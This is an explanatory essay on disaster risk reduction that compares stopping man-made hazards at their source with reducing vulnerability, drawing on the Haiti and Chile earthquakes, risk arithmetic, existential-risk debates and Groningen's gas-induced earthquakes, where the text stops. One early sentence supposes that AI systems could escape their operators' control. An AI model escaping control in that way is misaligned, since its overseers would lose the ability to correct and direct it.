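# Reducing vulnerability or stopping man-made hazards at their source

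## How disaster risk reduction treats hazards

Disaster risk reduction is the field of public policy concerned with acting before disasters to reduce the losses they cause. Its practitioners write building codes, map flood plains, run warning systems and plan evacuations. Within the United Nations, the Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) coordinates the work. The field developed in response to earthquakes, storms and floods. Since people cannot prevent earthquakes, most of its effort goes into vulnerability reduction, which means protecting people and their property so that a given earthquake or storm does less harm.

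Other dangers come from human activity. Gas extraction can set off earthquakes, a laboratory can release a pathogen, and AI companies build systems that could help attackers or escape their operators' control. At least in principle, these dangers also allow source prevention, which means stopping, limiting or changing the activity that produces them. How far the older approach of reducing vulnerability can cover man-made dangers depends on what its practitioners mean by a hazard and what they think anyone can do about one.

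### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

UNDRR's *Hazard*, an entry in the field's official terminology, defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society or degrade the environment. Hazards can be natural, anthropogenic (coming wholly or mainly from human activities and choices) or socionatural (a mixture of the two). The definition covers man-made dangers other than armed conflict, which has its own body of law.

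*Understanding disaster risk*, on UNDRR's public information site PreventionWeb, defines two more terms, exposure and vulnerability. Exposure is the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets that lie where a hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is any physical, social, economic or environmental condition that makes those people and assets more susceptible to harm. If a school stands near an active fault, the earthquakes the fault can produce are the hazard, the building and its pupils are exposed, and the missing steel in the walls is a vulnerability.

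The usual way to combine the three is a product, which appears in this form in PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Suppose that a destructive earthquake has a 1% chance of striking a town of 10,000 people in any one year, and that it would kill 2% of them. The expected toll is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.02, or 2 deaths a year. Strengthening the buildings so that the same earthquake would kill only 1% would reduce the expected toll to 1 death a year. Moving half of the residents elsewhere would have the same effect, as would halving the chance of the earthquake, though nobody knows how to do that. Reducing any of the three factors to zero would eliminate the risk.

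Treating risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability is a simplification. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) formally defines it only as some function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, meaning the resources a society has for managing risk. Analysts who calculate risk for insurers or planners also need more than one number for each factor. For earthquakes, they multiply the probability of each possible strength of shaking by the assets it would reach and the share of them it would destroy, then add up the results. They need a separate vulnerability figure for each strength because a house that survives moderate shaking may collapse in violent shaking. The expected yearly loss is a sensible measure only for a society that will survive to average its losses over many years, so it does not suit irreversible catastrophes.

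The preference for reducing exposure and vulnerability comes from a judgement about what people can change, since the arithmetic itself favours no factor. According to the earthquake entry in UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Hazard Information Profiles* (2021), no technology yet exists for reducing earthquake hazards, so the remedy is to strengthen buildings. Mead (2022), in *Disaster Risk Reduction in an Unstable World*, makes the same argument about all natural hazards: since people cannot make them less severe, the main opportunity is to reduce vulnerability and exposure.

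### Haiti and Chile in 2010

A standard illustration in disaster risk reduction compares two earthquakes from 2010. On 12 January, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti about 25 km from the capital, Port-au-Prince. On 27 February, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck central Chile and released about 500 times as much energy.

The death toll from Chile's 2010 earthquake and tsunami is fairly well established. The United States Geological Survey's *Report on the 2010 Chilean earthquake and tsunami response* (2011), which presents the findings of an American delegation that visited that summer, lists 521 people confirmed dead and another 56 missing and presumed lost in the tsunami.

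The death toll from Haiti's earthquake is disputed. The government first reported 230,000 dead, then raised the figure to 316,000 on the first anniversary without explaining why. Columbia Journalism Review's *Two Years Later, Haitian Earthquake Death Toll in Dispute* (2012) traces the rival estimates. A study in the journal *Medicine, Conflict and Survival* estimated 158,000 deaths, while a survey for USAID, the American aid agency, estimated between 46,190 and 84,961. The survey team interviewed nearly 2,000 residents around Port-au-Prince about who lived in each house before and after the earthquake, calculated the average deaths for each class of building damage, and extrapolated to 3 million people. A USAID official later objected that the sample was unrepresentative and missed heavily damaged areas in the countryside, according to KFF Health News' *Flaws Identified In U.S. Haiti Quake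 Death Toll Report, USAID Official Says*.

*Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll* (Daniell, Khazai and Wenzel, 2013) is probably the most careful reconstruction of the toll. It gives most weight to the government's district-by-district count, corrected for an error in the number of wrecked buildings. Official damage reports implied that about 136,600 buildings needed rebuilding, but engineers who later surveyed the buildings one by one found 80,000. The paper's most likely toll is about 137,000, within a range of 122,000 to 167,000. The researchers admit that the weights behind that range are their own judgement. Their case against the figure of 316,000 is harder to dismiss, because a toll that high would have required crews to find another 327 bodies every day from April 2010 until the earthquake's first anniversary.

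Haiti lost far more people than Chile whichever of the disputed estimates is used. The lowest is about 80 times Chile's death toll, and the highest is about 550 times.

Building codes explain only part of the difference between Haiti and Chile. Magnitude measures the energy a fault releases, but houses collapse because of the shaking beneath them. Lovett, in *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*, collected seismologists' explanations soon after the Chilean earthquake. Shaking weakens quickly with distance, both horizontal and vertical, and the Chilean rupture was deeper and mostly offshore. Giant earthquakes also release much of their extra energy as slow vibrations, which spread the damage over a larger area but don't knock down walls much more effectively. Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* gives a depth of 13 km in Haiti and 35 km in Chile, with the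 epicentres 25 km from Port-au-Prince and 105 km from Concepción. On the Mercalli scale of local shaking, three Haitian towns reached grade X ("extreme"), while no Chilean town on the list exceeded grade VIII ("severe").

The record for Port-au-Prince itself is less clear. Florida International University lists it at grade VIII, the same as Concepción, in which case buildings and crowding would explain nearly all of the difference in losses between the two cities. *Tale of 2 quakes*, a Lawrence Journal-World report from the time, counted the capital among the places with "violent" to "extreme" shaking and added that the ground beneath it is unstable. The scale also makes it hard to separate hazard from vulnerability, because its upper grades describe damage to buildings.

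The evidence on construction is still strong. About 12 million Chileans, three quarters of the population, were in areas of strong shaking. USGS reports that the earthquake destroyed only five engineer-designed buildings, although more than 350,000 housing units were also lost. Chile had a strict building code and enforced it. A law also made owners liable for ten years for losses from any failure to apply the code during construction, and many of the people the delegation met named that law as a prime reason for the buildings' performance.

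Haiti had almost nothing comparable. Hou and Shi (2011), in *Haiti 2010 Earthquake*, report that Haitians worried about hurricanes and protected themselves mainly by building in concrete. With no standard for earthquake resistance, the heavy houses trapped people when the earthquake struck. Daniell and colleagues note that luxury hotels and the UN mission's headquarters also collapsed, while in the slum of Cité Soleil, where single-storey houses had sheet-metal roofs, damage was high but casualties were lower. Vulnerability is always specific to a hazard, and protection against one hazard can increase vulnerability to another.

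Hou and Shi also propose Kobe, Japan, as a fairer comparison than Chile, because its 1995 earthquake was close to Haiti's in magnitude, depth and distance.

| | Haiti 2010 | Kobe 1995 | Chile 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.0 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Depth | 13 km | 16 km | 35 km |
| Distance from epicentre to city | 25 km (Port-au-Prince) | 20 km | 105 km (Concepción) |
| Deaths | 46,000 to 316,000 | 6,434 | 577, including missing |

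Haiti lost about 21 times as many people as Kobe, by the estimate of 137,000 deaths, even though the hazards were roughly matched. Port-au-Prince was larger and far more crowded, so exposure explains some of the difference, but much of it must be due to construction. Kobe lost about 11 times as many people as Chile, despite Japan's wealth, partly because many of its buildings were older than the code and surely also because the earthquake was shallow and next to the city. These ratios are crude, but they suggest that building codes saved a very large number of lives, and that depth and distance explain a good deal of the difference in deaths often credited to the codes.

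The pattern holds beyond these cases. In *Corruption kills*, Ambraseys and Bilham (2011) compared earthquake deaths since 1980 with national income and perceived corruption. They found that about 83% of deaths from building collapse occurred in countries more corrupt than their income would predict, though they concede that the correlation cannot cleanly separate corruption from poverty. Their analysis also shows a limit of vulnerability reduction, because a country that ended corrupt building tomorrow would still have decades of bad buildings, which they think may be too expensive to fix.

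### How disasters stopped being natural

The idea that people share the blame for disasters is old. After the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, Rousseau wrote to Voltaire that the crowding of the city had added to the toll. The modern argument dates from 1976, when Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published a short article in *Nature* called *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*. They observed that disasters were becoming more frequent and deadlier, yet no change in geology or climate could account for it. They argued that people had become more vulnerable, above all in poor countries, because of social and economic conditions that people could change.

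The 1976 article met a cool reception at first because many academics and development workers could not see how anyone would prevent an act of God. At the time, the UN dealt with disasters mainly by sending relief. Mead's history traces its slow shift away from that approach: a Disaster Relief Office in 1971, an International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction in the 1990s, a first major international framework at Yokohama in 1994, and, at the end of that decade, the UN body that later became UNDRR. By then the article's argument was close to doctrine. PreventionWeb now runs a campaign page, *Stop writing about Natural Disasters*, with the message that many hazards cannot be prevented but disasters can.

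This was a real political advance, because governments that let builders leave out steel reinforcement could no longer blame nature. But the slogan still treats the hazard as natural and places human choice in vulnerability and exposure. That division is right for an earthquake on a tectonic fault, but it fits badly when the hazard results from someone's decision. In such cases, the reasoning of O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner, taken to its conclusion, would assign responsibility to the people who make the hazard as well as to those who leave others unprotected.

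### What governments agreed at Sendai

The scope of the field's main international agreement, the United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* (2015), does not quite match its goal. Governments adopted the framework at a conference in Sendai, Japan.

Paragraph 15 applies the framework to disasters from "natural or man-made hazards" and from related environmental, technological and biological hazards. Read alone, the paragraph easily covers a laboratory accident, and it takes only slightly more interpretation to include a dangerous piece of software. The UN's catalogue of hazards, most recently in UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profile* (2025), also includes both natural and human-made hazards.

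The goal, in paragraph 17, opens just as broadly. It commits states to preventing new disaster risk and reducing existing risk, and it lists almost every kind of measure a state can take, including legal, technological and political ones. A qualifying clause then limits these to measures that prevent or lessen "hazard exposure and vulnerability to disaster", make countries better prepared for disasters, and in this way build resilience, the ability to withstand a hazard and recover from it. "Hazard exposure" here means exposure to hazards. A law that shut down a dangerous activity would serve the opening commitment, but it does not obviously fit the qualifying clause.

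Under the framework's seven global targets, governments promised to reduce deaths, the number of people affected, economic losses and damage to critical infrastructure, and to expand national strategies, international cooperation and early warning. No target concerns how often hazards occur or how severe they are. A state that closed a hazardous plant would contribute to the targets only indirectly, by preventing losses.

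UNDRR's terminology also favors reducing vulnerability over stopping hazards at their source. It defines *prevention* as activities and measures to avoid existing and new disaster risks, which seems to include source prevention, but the explanatory note describes prevention as reducing vulnerability and exposure until the risk disappears. Its examples are dams and embankments that eliminate flood risk, rules against settlement in high-risk zones, critical buildings designed to survive any likely earthquake, and immunization, none of which involves stopping an activity that generates a hazard.

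Disaster specialists use "mitigation" to mean lessening the impact of a hazardous event. In its *Mitigation* entry, UNDRR warns readers that climate policy uses the word for cutting the greenhouse gas emissions that are the source of climate change. Action at the source therefore appears in the disaster field's own dictionary, but as another field's meaning of the word.

### Do disaster specialists take hazards as given?

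UNDRR's own examples of prevention show that disaster risk reduction sometimes acts on hazards themselves, as well as reducing harm to the people exposed to them.

Embankments keep water out of a town without reducing the rain or stopping the river from rising. This lowers the probability of a flood there, which is part of the hazard term in the product. Mead cites an estimate that flood protection in Bangladesh cuts the likelihood of floods from 20% to 4% and avoids 123 dollars of damage for every dollar spent. If the other two factors stay the same, the risk also drops to a fifth. Healthy reefs can offer similar protection. In the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, according to Mead, the damage reached 50 metres inland at Hikkaduwa in Sri Lanka, where the coral was protected, and 1.5 km inland at nearby Peraliya, where miners had stripped it.

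A vaccine makes the person who receives it less vulnerable, and if enough people are vaccinated, it also reduces the hazard to unvaccinated people because the pathogen has too few hosts to keep spreading. This is why smallpox no longer circulates anywhere. UNDRR classifies immunization as a way to reduce vulnerability and exposure, which leaves out its effect on the hazard itself.

Some of the field's theorists do not regard hazards as purely natural. In its *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, the UN body UNISDR (now UNDRR) preferred the term "physical" hazard, because urbanization, environmental degradation and climate change shape floods and droughts so much that the natural and human parts are hard to separate. In *Unnatural hazards*, Kelman and Golding ask whether hazards themselves are natural, a question long asked about disasters.

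The best evidence against the critic is in the Sendai Framework. In paragraph 6, governments called for "accountability for disaster risk creation" and listed climate change, weak regulation and the unsustainable use of natural resources among the drivers of risk. The wording implies that those who produce risk should be held responsible. On any ordinary reading, they include a mining company whose operations shake a town and a developer who builds on a flood plain.

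Even so, the paragraph does not specify who should answer for creating risk, to whom, or with what penalty. The same sentence presents the prevention of new risks as a result of reducing exposure and vulnerability. On climate change, the clearest case of a hazard with identifiable producers, paragraph 13 defers to the mandate of the UN climate convention.

A narrower criticism still holds, which is that disaster specialists seldom tell the producer of a hazard to stop. They do act on hazards, but mostly at some point between the origin and the people at risk, with a wall, a reef or a vaccine. For most of its history this mattered little, because the field dealt mainly with hazards such as floods and earthquakes, which have no producer.

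Whether it is better to stop an activity that produces a hazard or to protect the people it threatens depends on whether anyone can control the source, what drawbacks that control has, and how much protection can achieve if control fails. The cases below cover these three questions.

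## When to act on the hazard and when on vulnerability

In 1970 William Haddon, an American physician and road safety official, published *On the Escape of Tigers*, a short paper that set out ten strategies for reducing injuries. He had concluded that most injuries happen when energy reaches the body in larger amounts or at faster rates than the body can withstand, whether it comes from a moving car, a fire or a live wire. It is therefore possible to intervene at any point between the source and the body. His 1980 paper, *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, extended the strategies to hazards of all kinds, including microbes, oil spills and governments that wage war.

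| Strategy | Haddon's examples |
|---|---|
| Prevent the creation of the hazard | Not producing plutonium, thalidomide or LSD |
| Reduce the amount created | Lower vehicle speeds, less lead in paint |
| Prevent the release of a hazard that exists | Pasteurizing milk, impounding nuclear waste |
| Change the rate or place of its release | Brakes, reactor control rods |
| Separate it from people in time or space | Isolating the sick, evacuation |
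| Put a barrier in between | Surgeons' gloves, containment structures |
| Change the hazard's basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away on impact |
| Make people and things more resistant | Immunization, earthquake-resistant buildings |
| Begin to counter the damage | Freeing trapped miners |
| Repair and rehabilitate | Cosmetic surgery, rebuilding after earthquakes |

Not creating a hazard and creating less of it are both source prevention. The daily work of disaster risk reduction, such as evacuation plans, building codes and reconstruction, comes further down the list. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, argue that the first strategy, not creating the hazard, makes people question hazards they had assumed were inevitable. Cigarettes, certain handguns and toys with lead paint exist only because someone chooses to make them.

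Haddon thought that a later measure was sometimes better than an earlier one, and he warned that the list was no formula for particular cases. Polio was one of his examples. Closing swimming pools would keep children away from the virus, but vaccination works better even though it acts later, because families don't have to keep changing their behaviour. Car crashes were another example. In a 1942 study of people who had survived long falls, Hugh De Haven found that the body can withstand surprisingly large forces if they are very brief. Haddon inferred that most people killed in car crashes would have survived in better-designed cars, so society could prevent most of these deaths without giving up driving.

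He favoured measures that require no effort from the people they protect, and he wanted the few executives who decide how cars are built to bear more responsibility. The manufacturers preferred to stress drivers' responsibility. By 1980 the American government had spent more than 12 years in conflict over whether to require automatic crash protection. A hazard is easier to regulate when it has only a few producers, but a few large producers can also resist regulation for a long time.

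### The chance of a loss and its size

At about the same time, the economists Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, drew a similar distinction between self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its size. For a homeowner, a burglar alarm is self-protection and a safe is self-insurance. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, applied the distinction to countries and their security.

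Preventing a hazard at its source makes a loss less likely, while reducing vulnerability makes the worst case less severe. Suppose that an alarm and a safe cost $100 each, and that a burglar would otherwise take $1,000. The burglar may come despite the alarm, so the worst outcome with it is a loss of $1,100. With a safe that protects half of the valuables, the worst outcome is a loss of $600. Someone who mainly fears the worst case has a clear reason to buy the safe. The alarm, as Ehrlich and Becker suspected, may appeal just as much to a gambler as to a cautious person. Vulnerability reduction has the advantage of still helping after source prevention has failed, but only where effective protection can be built.

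Insurance and public compensation can weaken the incentives to reduce vulnerability and hazards. A homeowner with full cover has little reason to pay for an alarm unless the insurer can check that it is installed and lowers the premium. Similarly, if a public fund repairs every house that an industrial activity damages, the company responsible saves nothing by operating more carefully. Charging the company for the damage would give it a reason to take more care, but this works only for losses that the company can afford to pay and that leave survivors to claim compensation.

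Economists call both kinds of effort prevention. In *Prevention and Precaution*, Courbage, Peter and colleagues reserve "precaution" for action against a possible harm while information is limited but may improve. A temporary halt to a new activity is precaution in this sense, and the case for it is stronger if people expect to learn something useful during the halt.

### Three layers of defence against extinction

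Rescue, repair and insurance all need survivors. For dangers that might leave none, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide defence into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale. Resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild even if it does. A danger must get past all three layers to cause extinction, so its probability of doing so is a product:

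p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. The formula resembles the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but c, g and e are the chances that successive defences fail.

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves p, whatever the other two are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relative changes and ignoring absolute ones. Cutting g from 20% to 10% halves p, but cutting it from 90% to 80%, also 10 percentage points, reduces p by only a ninth. A planner should ask how many times they could halve each probability with the money available.

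If a large asteroid struck, for example, hardly anything could stop the damage from becoming global, so g is close to 100% and money spent on lowering it would be wasted. Telescopes and ways to deflect asteroids would lower c, and secure food production would lower e. For dangers that every layer has a decent chance of stopping, the paper recommends spending on all three, because the first measures in each layer tend to be the cheapest. This applies only to a large budget, since a small one should go entirely to the layer where it achieves most.

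### The choice in numbers

A two-factor version shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and if it happens, there is a 50% chance humanity never recovers. The 50% figure combines the last two layers. It covers both extinction and a permanent collapse that leaves some people alive, which is also an existential catastrophe.

The yearly chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. The chance of avoiding one for 100 years in a row is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 61%. The risk over the century is the remaining 39%. In general, if a is the yearly chance of the event and u is the chance that it is unrecoverable:

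risk over a century = 1 − (1 − a × u)¹⁰⁰

| Yearly chance of the event | Chance that it is unrecoverable | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 22% |
| 1% | 25% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 12% |
| 1% | 95% | 61.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 59.5% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 38% |

When the chance of an unrecoverable outcome starts at 50%, source prevention and vulnerability reduction are equally good. Halving either number brings the century's risk down from 39% to 22%, and halving both brings it down to 12%. (The risk doesn't fall by exactly half because some of the catastrophes avoided would have come after an earlier one had already ended everything.)

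The symmetry breaks down when people can hardly protect themselves against a hazard. If 95% of such events would be unrecoverable, and the best available defences reduce that only to 90%, the century's risk falls from 61.5% to 59.5%. Halving the yearly chance of the event would instead reduce the century's risk to 38%. This is the core of the argument for preventing extreme hazards at their source. The argument requires only that halving the chance of the event is possible and that little can be done about its consequences.

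The yearly chance can change over a century, however. Suppose a ban stops the catastrophe for 20 years and then collapses. In the case where the century's risk starts at 39%, the ban alone reduces it only to 33%. If people also use the 20 years to build defences that halve the chance of an unrecoverable outcome, the risk falls to 18%. So a ban can still be worth having even if people expect it to fail eventually, but much of its value depends on what they do in the meantime.

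### Where the arithmetic misleads

The table does not include cost. Cutting the chance of an unrecoverable outcome from 95% to 90% achieves little, and it would take about thirteen cuts of the same proportion to halve that chance. But if the first cut cost less than a thirteenth as much as halving the yearly chance of the event, it would be better value, at least at first. Preventing a hazard at its source can be very expensive when the hazard is a by-product of something people want, and the expense continues for as long as the restriction does.

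The table also leaves out deaths short of extinction. A global catastrophe is often defined as a worldwide disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. If one type of catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, and only one in a thousand were unrecoverable, the existential risk from it over a century would be about 0.1%. A medicine that halved the death toll without affecting the one-in-a-thousand chance would leave that risk unchanged, but it would save an average of 400 million lives per century. How to weigh those lives against a small reduction in extinction risk is a moral question. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that on many moral views extinction is far worse than the deaths alone, because it also removes all future generations. People who reject those views should give more weight to reducing vulnerability than the table does.

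The most serious problem is that the factors may not be independent. People change their behaviour in response to defences, whereas earthquakes don't get stronger because a town reinforces its schools. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002) point out in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* that protecting one target may increase the danger to others if terrorists switch between them. Safety features in cars may likewise change how people drive. If better defences halve the chance that a dangerous activity leads to an unrecoverable outcome, but reassure people so much that they carry it out twice as often, the overall risk is unchanged.

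Reducing vulnerability can also make an attack less likely. A terrorist who expects everyone to be vaccinated has less reason to spread the disease. Whether a defence does more to deter attacks or to limit their harm depends on the attacker's alternatives. An attacker who wants to kill everyone is the worst case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that such an attacker could anticipate the survivors' plans and act against them.

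People respond to source prevention as well. The threat of blame gives companies a reason to avoid dangerous activities, but also to hide accidents, which can delay the response. Measures in one layer can weaken another even when no one is acting strategically. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research into a treatment.

### The case against concentrating on hazards

Some researchers think the study of extreme risks already pays too much attention to hazards. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) apply the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability to existential catastrophe. They find that most earlier work concentrated on single dramatic events that could kill everyone directly, and they give several arguments against this focus.

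They accept that an asteroid or a nuclear war could be enough to end civilization, but argue that a fragile society might collapse after even a minor shock, or many small ones. They draw on historians of collapse, including Niall Ferguson, who compares civilizations to complex systems that look stable until a slight disturbance tips them into crisis. Earlier collapses were limited because civilizations were largely separate. Today most of the world shares energy markets, the internet and a few staple crops, so a failure could spread much further.

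If that is right, removing hazards one at a time could leave humanity nearly as fragile as before. Liu and colleagues imagine a world that defeats pandemics and nuclear war but succumbs to social strife or ecological collapse a few decades later. They call that world's sense of safety "symbolic". Politicians may also adopt a simple technical fix to avoid harder reforms.

They also argue that better institutions and less dependence on a handful of crops would help against many hazards, including some that nobody has thought of, and would be useful even if no catastrophe came. People can work on these weaknesses and on the hazards themselves at the same time.

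They sort vulnerabilities into four types according to how each arises:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with human existence. People need food, water and air, and there is little that a law can do about it.
- Passive vulnerabilities result from omission. Governments have not invested enough in refuges, for instance, or in alternative foods for a volcanic winter.
- Active vulnerabilities result from negligence in what people do build, such as centralized power grids that a solar flare could disable.
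- Intentional vulnerabilities exist because someone wants them. Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them against rivals, and nuclear powers accept some danger of accidental war in order to be able to launch quickly.

The four types of vulnerability draw attention to what governments could change, but they blur the distinction between hazard and vulnerability that the argument depends on. The lack of an asteroid defence programme counts as a passive vulnerability, although deflecting an asteroid acts on the hazard. The intentional type includes people who want to destroy humanity, whom most disaster specialists would call a source of hazards. Some of the disagreement with hazard-focused researchers is therefore about terminology.

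The historical evidence also supports the risk of collapse better than the risk of extinction. When past civilizations fell, people elsewhere carried on, and their descendants built new ones. Greater interdependence makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that nobody would recover. The argument about breadth seems stronger, because it requires only that the same repairs help against several larger shocks, even if small ones never end a civilization by themselves.

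Liu and colleagues concede that a small group of hazards are so large, and leave so little room for protection, that people can only manage the hazard "head-on". Their examples are remote: the shutdown of a simulated universe that we might unknowingly inhabit, and a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable. But the reasoning would apply to any hazard against which almost no protection works, like the one in the example whose chance of being unrecoverable could fall only from 95% to 90%. The two sides could agree on this principle and still disagree about which real hazards it covers. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that attempts to fix vulnerabilities may create new dangers, and that adding social causes to the analysis makes it harder to decide what to do.

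In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue more broadly that the most influential approach to existential risk neglects what other fields have learned about assessing risk, relies on moral views that few people share, and recommends dangerous countermeasures. Among other changes, they want the public to have more say in the field's policy recommendations. Their concern applies especially to stopping hazards at their source, because a government that believes it is preventing the end of the world can justify almost any restriction.

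### How much surveillance would source prevention need?

The countermeasure that critics cite most often comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which, despite its title, mostly proposes preventing hazards at their source. Robin Hanson's post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes the central thought experiment, in which the physicist Leo Szilard realizes that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban research in nuclear physics, or try to eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electric current. Otherwise, wars with homemade bombs might continue until nobody could build another.

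Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, civilization almost certainly gets destroyed unless governments are much better at policing and cooperation than they are now. He calls a technology with this effect a black ball, which humanity draws from an urn of possible inventions. The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible ways to make such a world safe: restrict technological development, ensure that there is no large population with the usual range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom concludes that a general solution would require far more policing and global governance.

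If only one person in a million wanted to use the glass-and-battery bomb, there would still be about 8,000 such people, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them before they acted. Normal policing would be useless because it catches most offenders after the crime. Since anyone might have the materials, the police would have to watch everyone.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises two objections: few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and it is unclear why we must assume that technology will continue to develop. The first objection matters less the easier the weapon is to make, because a very small fraction of eight billion people is still many people. The second is more interesting because, if governments could stop a dangerous technology from being developed, they would not need to watch everyone who might later use it.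 Stopping development is Haddon's first strategy, and it involves monitoring a much smaller group.

Other readers think that critics exaggerate Bostrom's position. One commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions of people. The commenter also quotes Bostrom as saying that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A passage reproduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* describes the case as only "pro tanto", meaning that it counts for something but other considerations may outweigh it. These qualifications matter, but they don't settle how large the probability is. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

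The main argument against worldwide surveillance is that it could itself cause an unrecoverable disaster. A government that could stop every terrorist could probably also stop every opponent, and might stay in power indefinitely. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which AI surveillance helps catch people who engineer a pandemic but also gives a totalitarian regime accurate targets. Surveillance would therefore have to reduce the risk of such attacks by more than it increases the risk of permanent totalitarian rule, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect.

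Source prevention does not always require so much surveillance. Haddon's first example was plutonium, which people make in reactors and separate in specialized plants. Inspectors can watch those facilities without watching everyone else. When a hazard has a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or a small group of suppliers, a government can control it with fairly ordinary regulation. Bostrom's thought experiment is frightening because it has no chokepoint. The amount of surveillance needed depends mainly on how many people could produce the hazard and whether they must all obtain something that is hard to get.

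### Five questions for each case

No single formula can choose between source prevention and vulnerability reduction, but five questions identify most of what the choice depends on.

1. **Who produces the hazard, and can anyone stop them?** Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish dangers that a few people could set off from those that require very many, with a rough boundary between a hundred thousand and a million. They also ask whether those people know about the harm and whether they intend it. Safety rules may be enough for a laboratory that wants to avoid accidents. They will not stop a terrorist, and a harmful activity shared by whole countries requires an agreement among governments.

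2. **What benefit would be lost?** Few people miss lead paint, but a ban on glass, metal and electricity would destroy the civilization it was meant to protect. Most cases are somewhere in between. The cost also depends on whether a safer substitute exists, and on whether a narrow restriction would remove most of the danger while leaving most of the benefit.

3. **Can people be protected in time?** An epidemic grows step by step, so early detection can make a large difference. Other catastrophes are global almost as soon as they begin, and against those only preparations made in advance are any use. A defence that works in principle may still take years to build and distribute.

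4. **Does the hazard respond to defences?** If an intelligent opponent can study a defence and find a way around it, its builders must keep improving it. If the opponent gives up, or if the hazard has no strategy at all, the same defence may last for decades. The people who produce a hazard may also take greater risks once they believe that everyone else is protected.

5. **Is recovery possible?** If it is, societies can learn from a failure and strengthen their defences before the next one. If it is not, the first failure is also the last, and measures that come into effect only after the event has begun may be worth very little.

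## Earthquakes caused by gas extraction in Groningen

Groningen, a province in the north-east of the Netherlands, has almost no natural earthquakes. In 1959 drillers found one of the world's largest gas fields there, near the village of Slochteren, and production began in 1963. According to DutchNews (2025), the area has had more than 1,600 earthquakes since the 1980s. They are far weaker than those in Haiti and Chile, and no collapsing house has killed anyone. But they have damaged homes across the province, and thousands of families still live in buildings that might not withstand a stronger one.

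Gas extraction caused these earthquakes, so the Dutch could stop the cause, and they did after years of delay. They have also spent more than a decade strengthening houses, so Groningen allows a fairly direct comparison between stopping a hazard at its source and reducing vulnerability to it.

### How gas extraction causes earthquakes

The gas fills the pores of a sandstone layer about 3 km underground, and its pressure helps the sandstone support the weight of the rock above. When a company extracts gas, the pressure falls, the sand grains bear more of the weight, and the layer compacts. The land at the surface then slowly sinks.

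Old faults cut through the sandstone, and the layer often lies at different depths on the two sides of a fault. The sides therefore compact unevenly, and stress builds up on the fault until it slips.

The strongest of these earthquakes had a magnitude of only 3.6, which would attract little notice in Chile. But natural earthquakes usually start deeper, 10 to 100 km down, so much less of their energy reaches any one house. Groningen's soft clay and peat can also amplify the shaking. *Groningers before Gas*, the 2023 report of the Dutch Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, notes that Groningen earthquakes of magnitude 3.6 and 3.4 produced the same peak ground acceleration, about a tenth of gravity, as the magnitude 5.8 earthquake at Roermond, in the south of the country, in 1992. For years nobody had enough instruments in place to notice this, and officials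 judged the danger by magnitude alone.

### From denial to Huizinge

People in the municipality of Loppersum felt light tremors as early as 1976. After an earthquake near Assen on 26 December 1986, a local geographer, Meent van der Sluis, blamed the gas field. A spokesman for NAM, the Shell and ExxonMobil joint venture that ran the field, called the idea a fairy tale. In 1990 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was checking NAM's figures on subsidence, put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more in the next 50 years at less than 10%.

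NAM and the national weather and earthquake service, KNMI, accepted the link between gas extraction and earthquakes only in 1993, after a joint study. That study predicted that no earthquake would exceed magnitude 3.3. KNMI raised the maximum to 3.8 in 1998 and to 3.9 in 2004. Companies and ministers treated 3.9 as a firm upper limit, although KNMI's own calculation left a 16% chance of a stronger earthquake.

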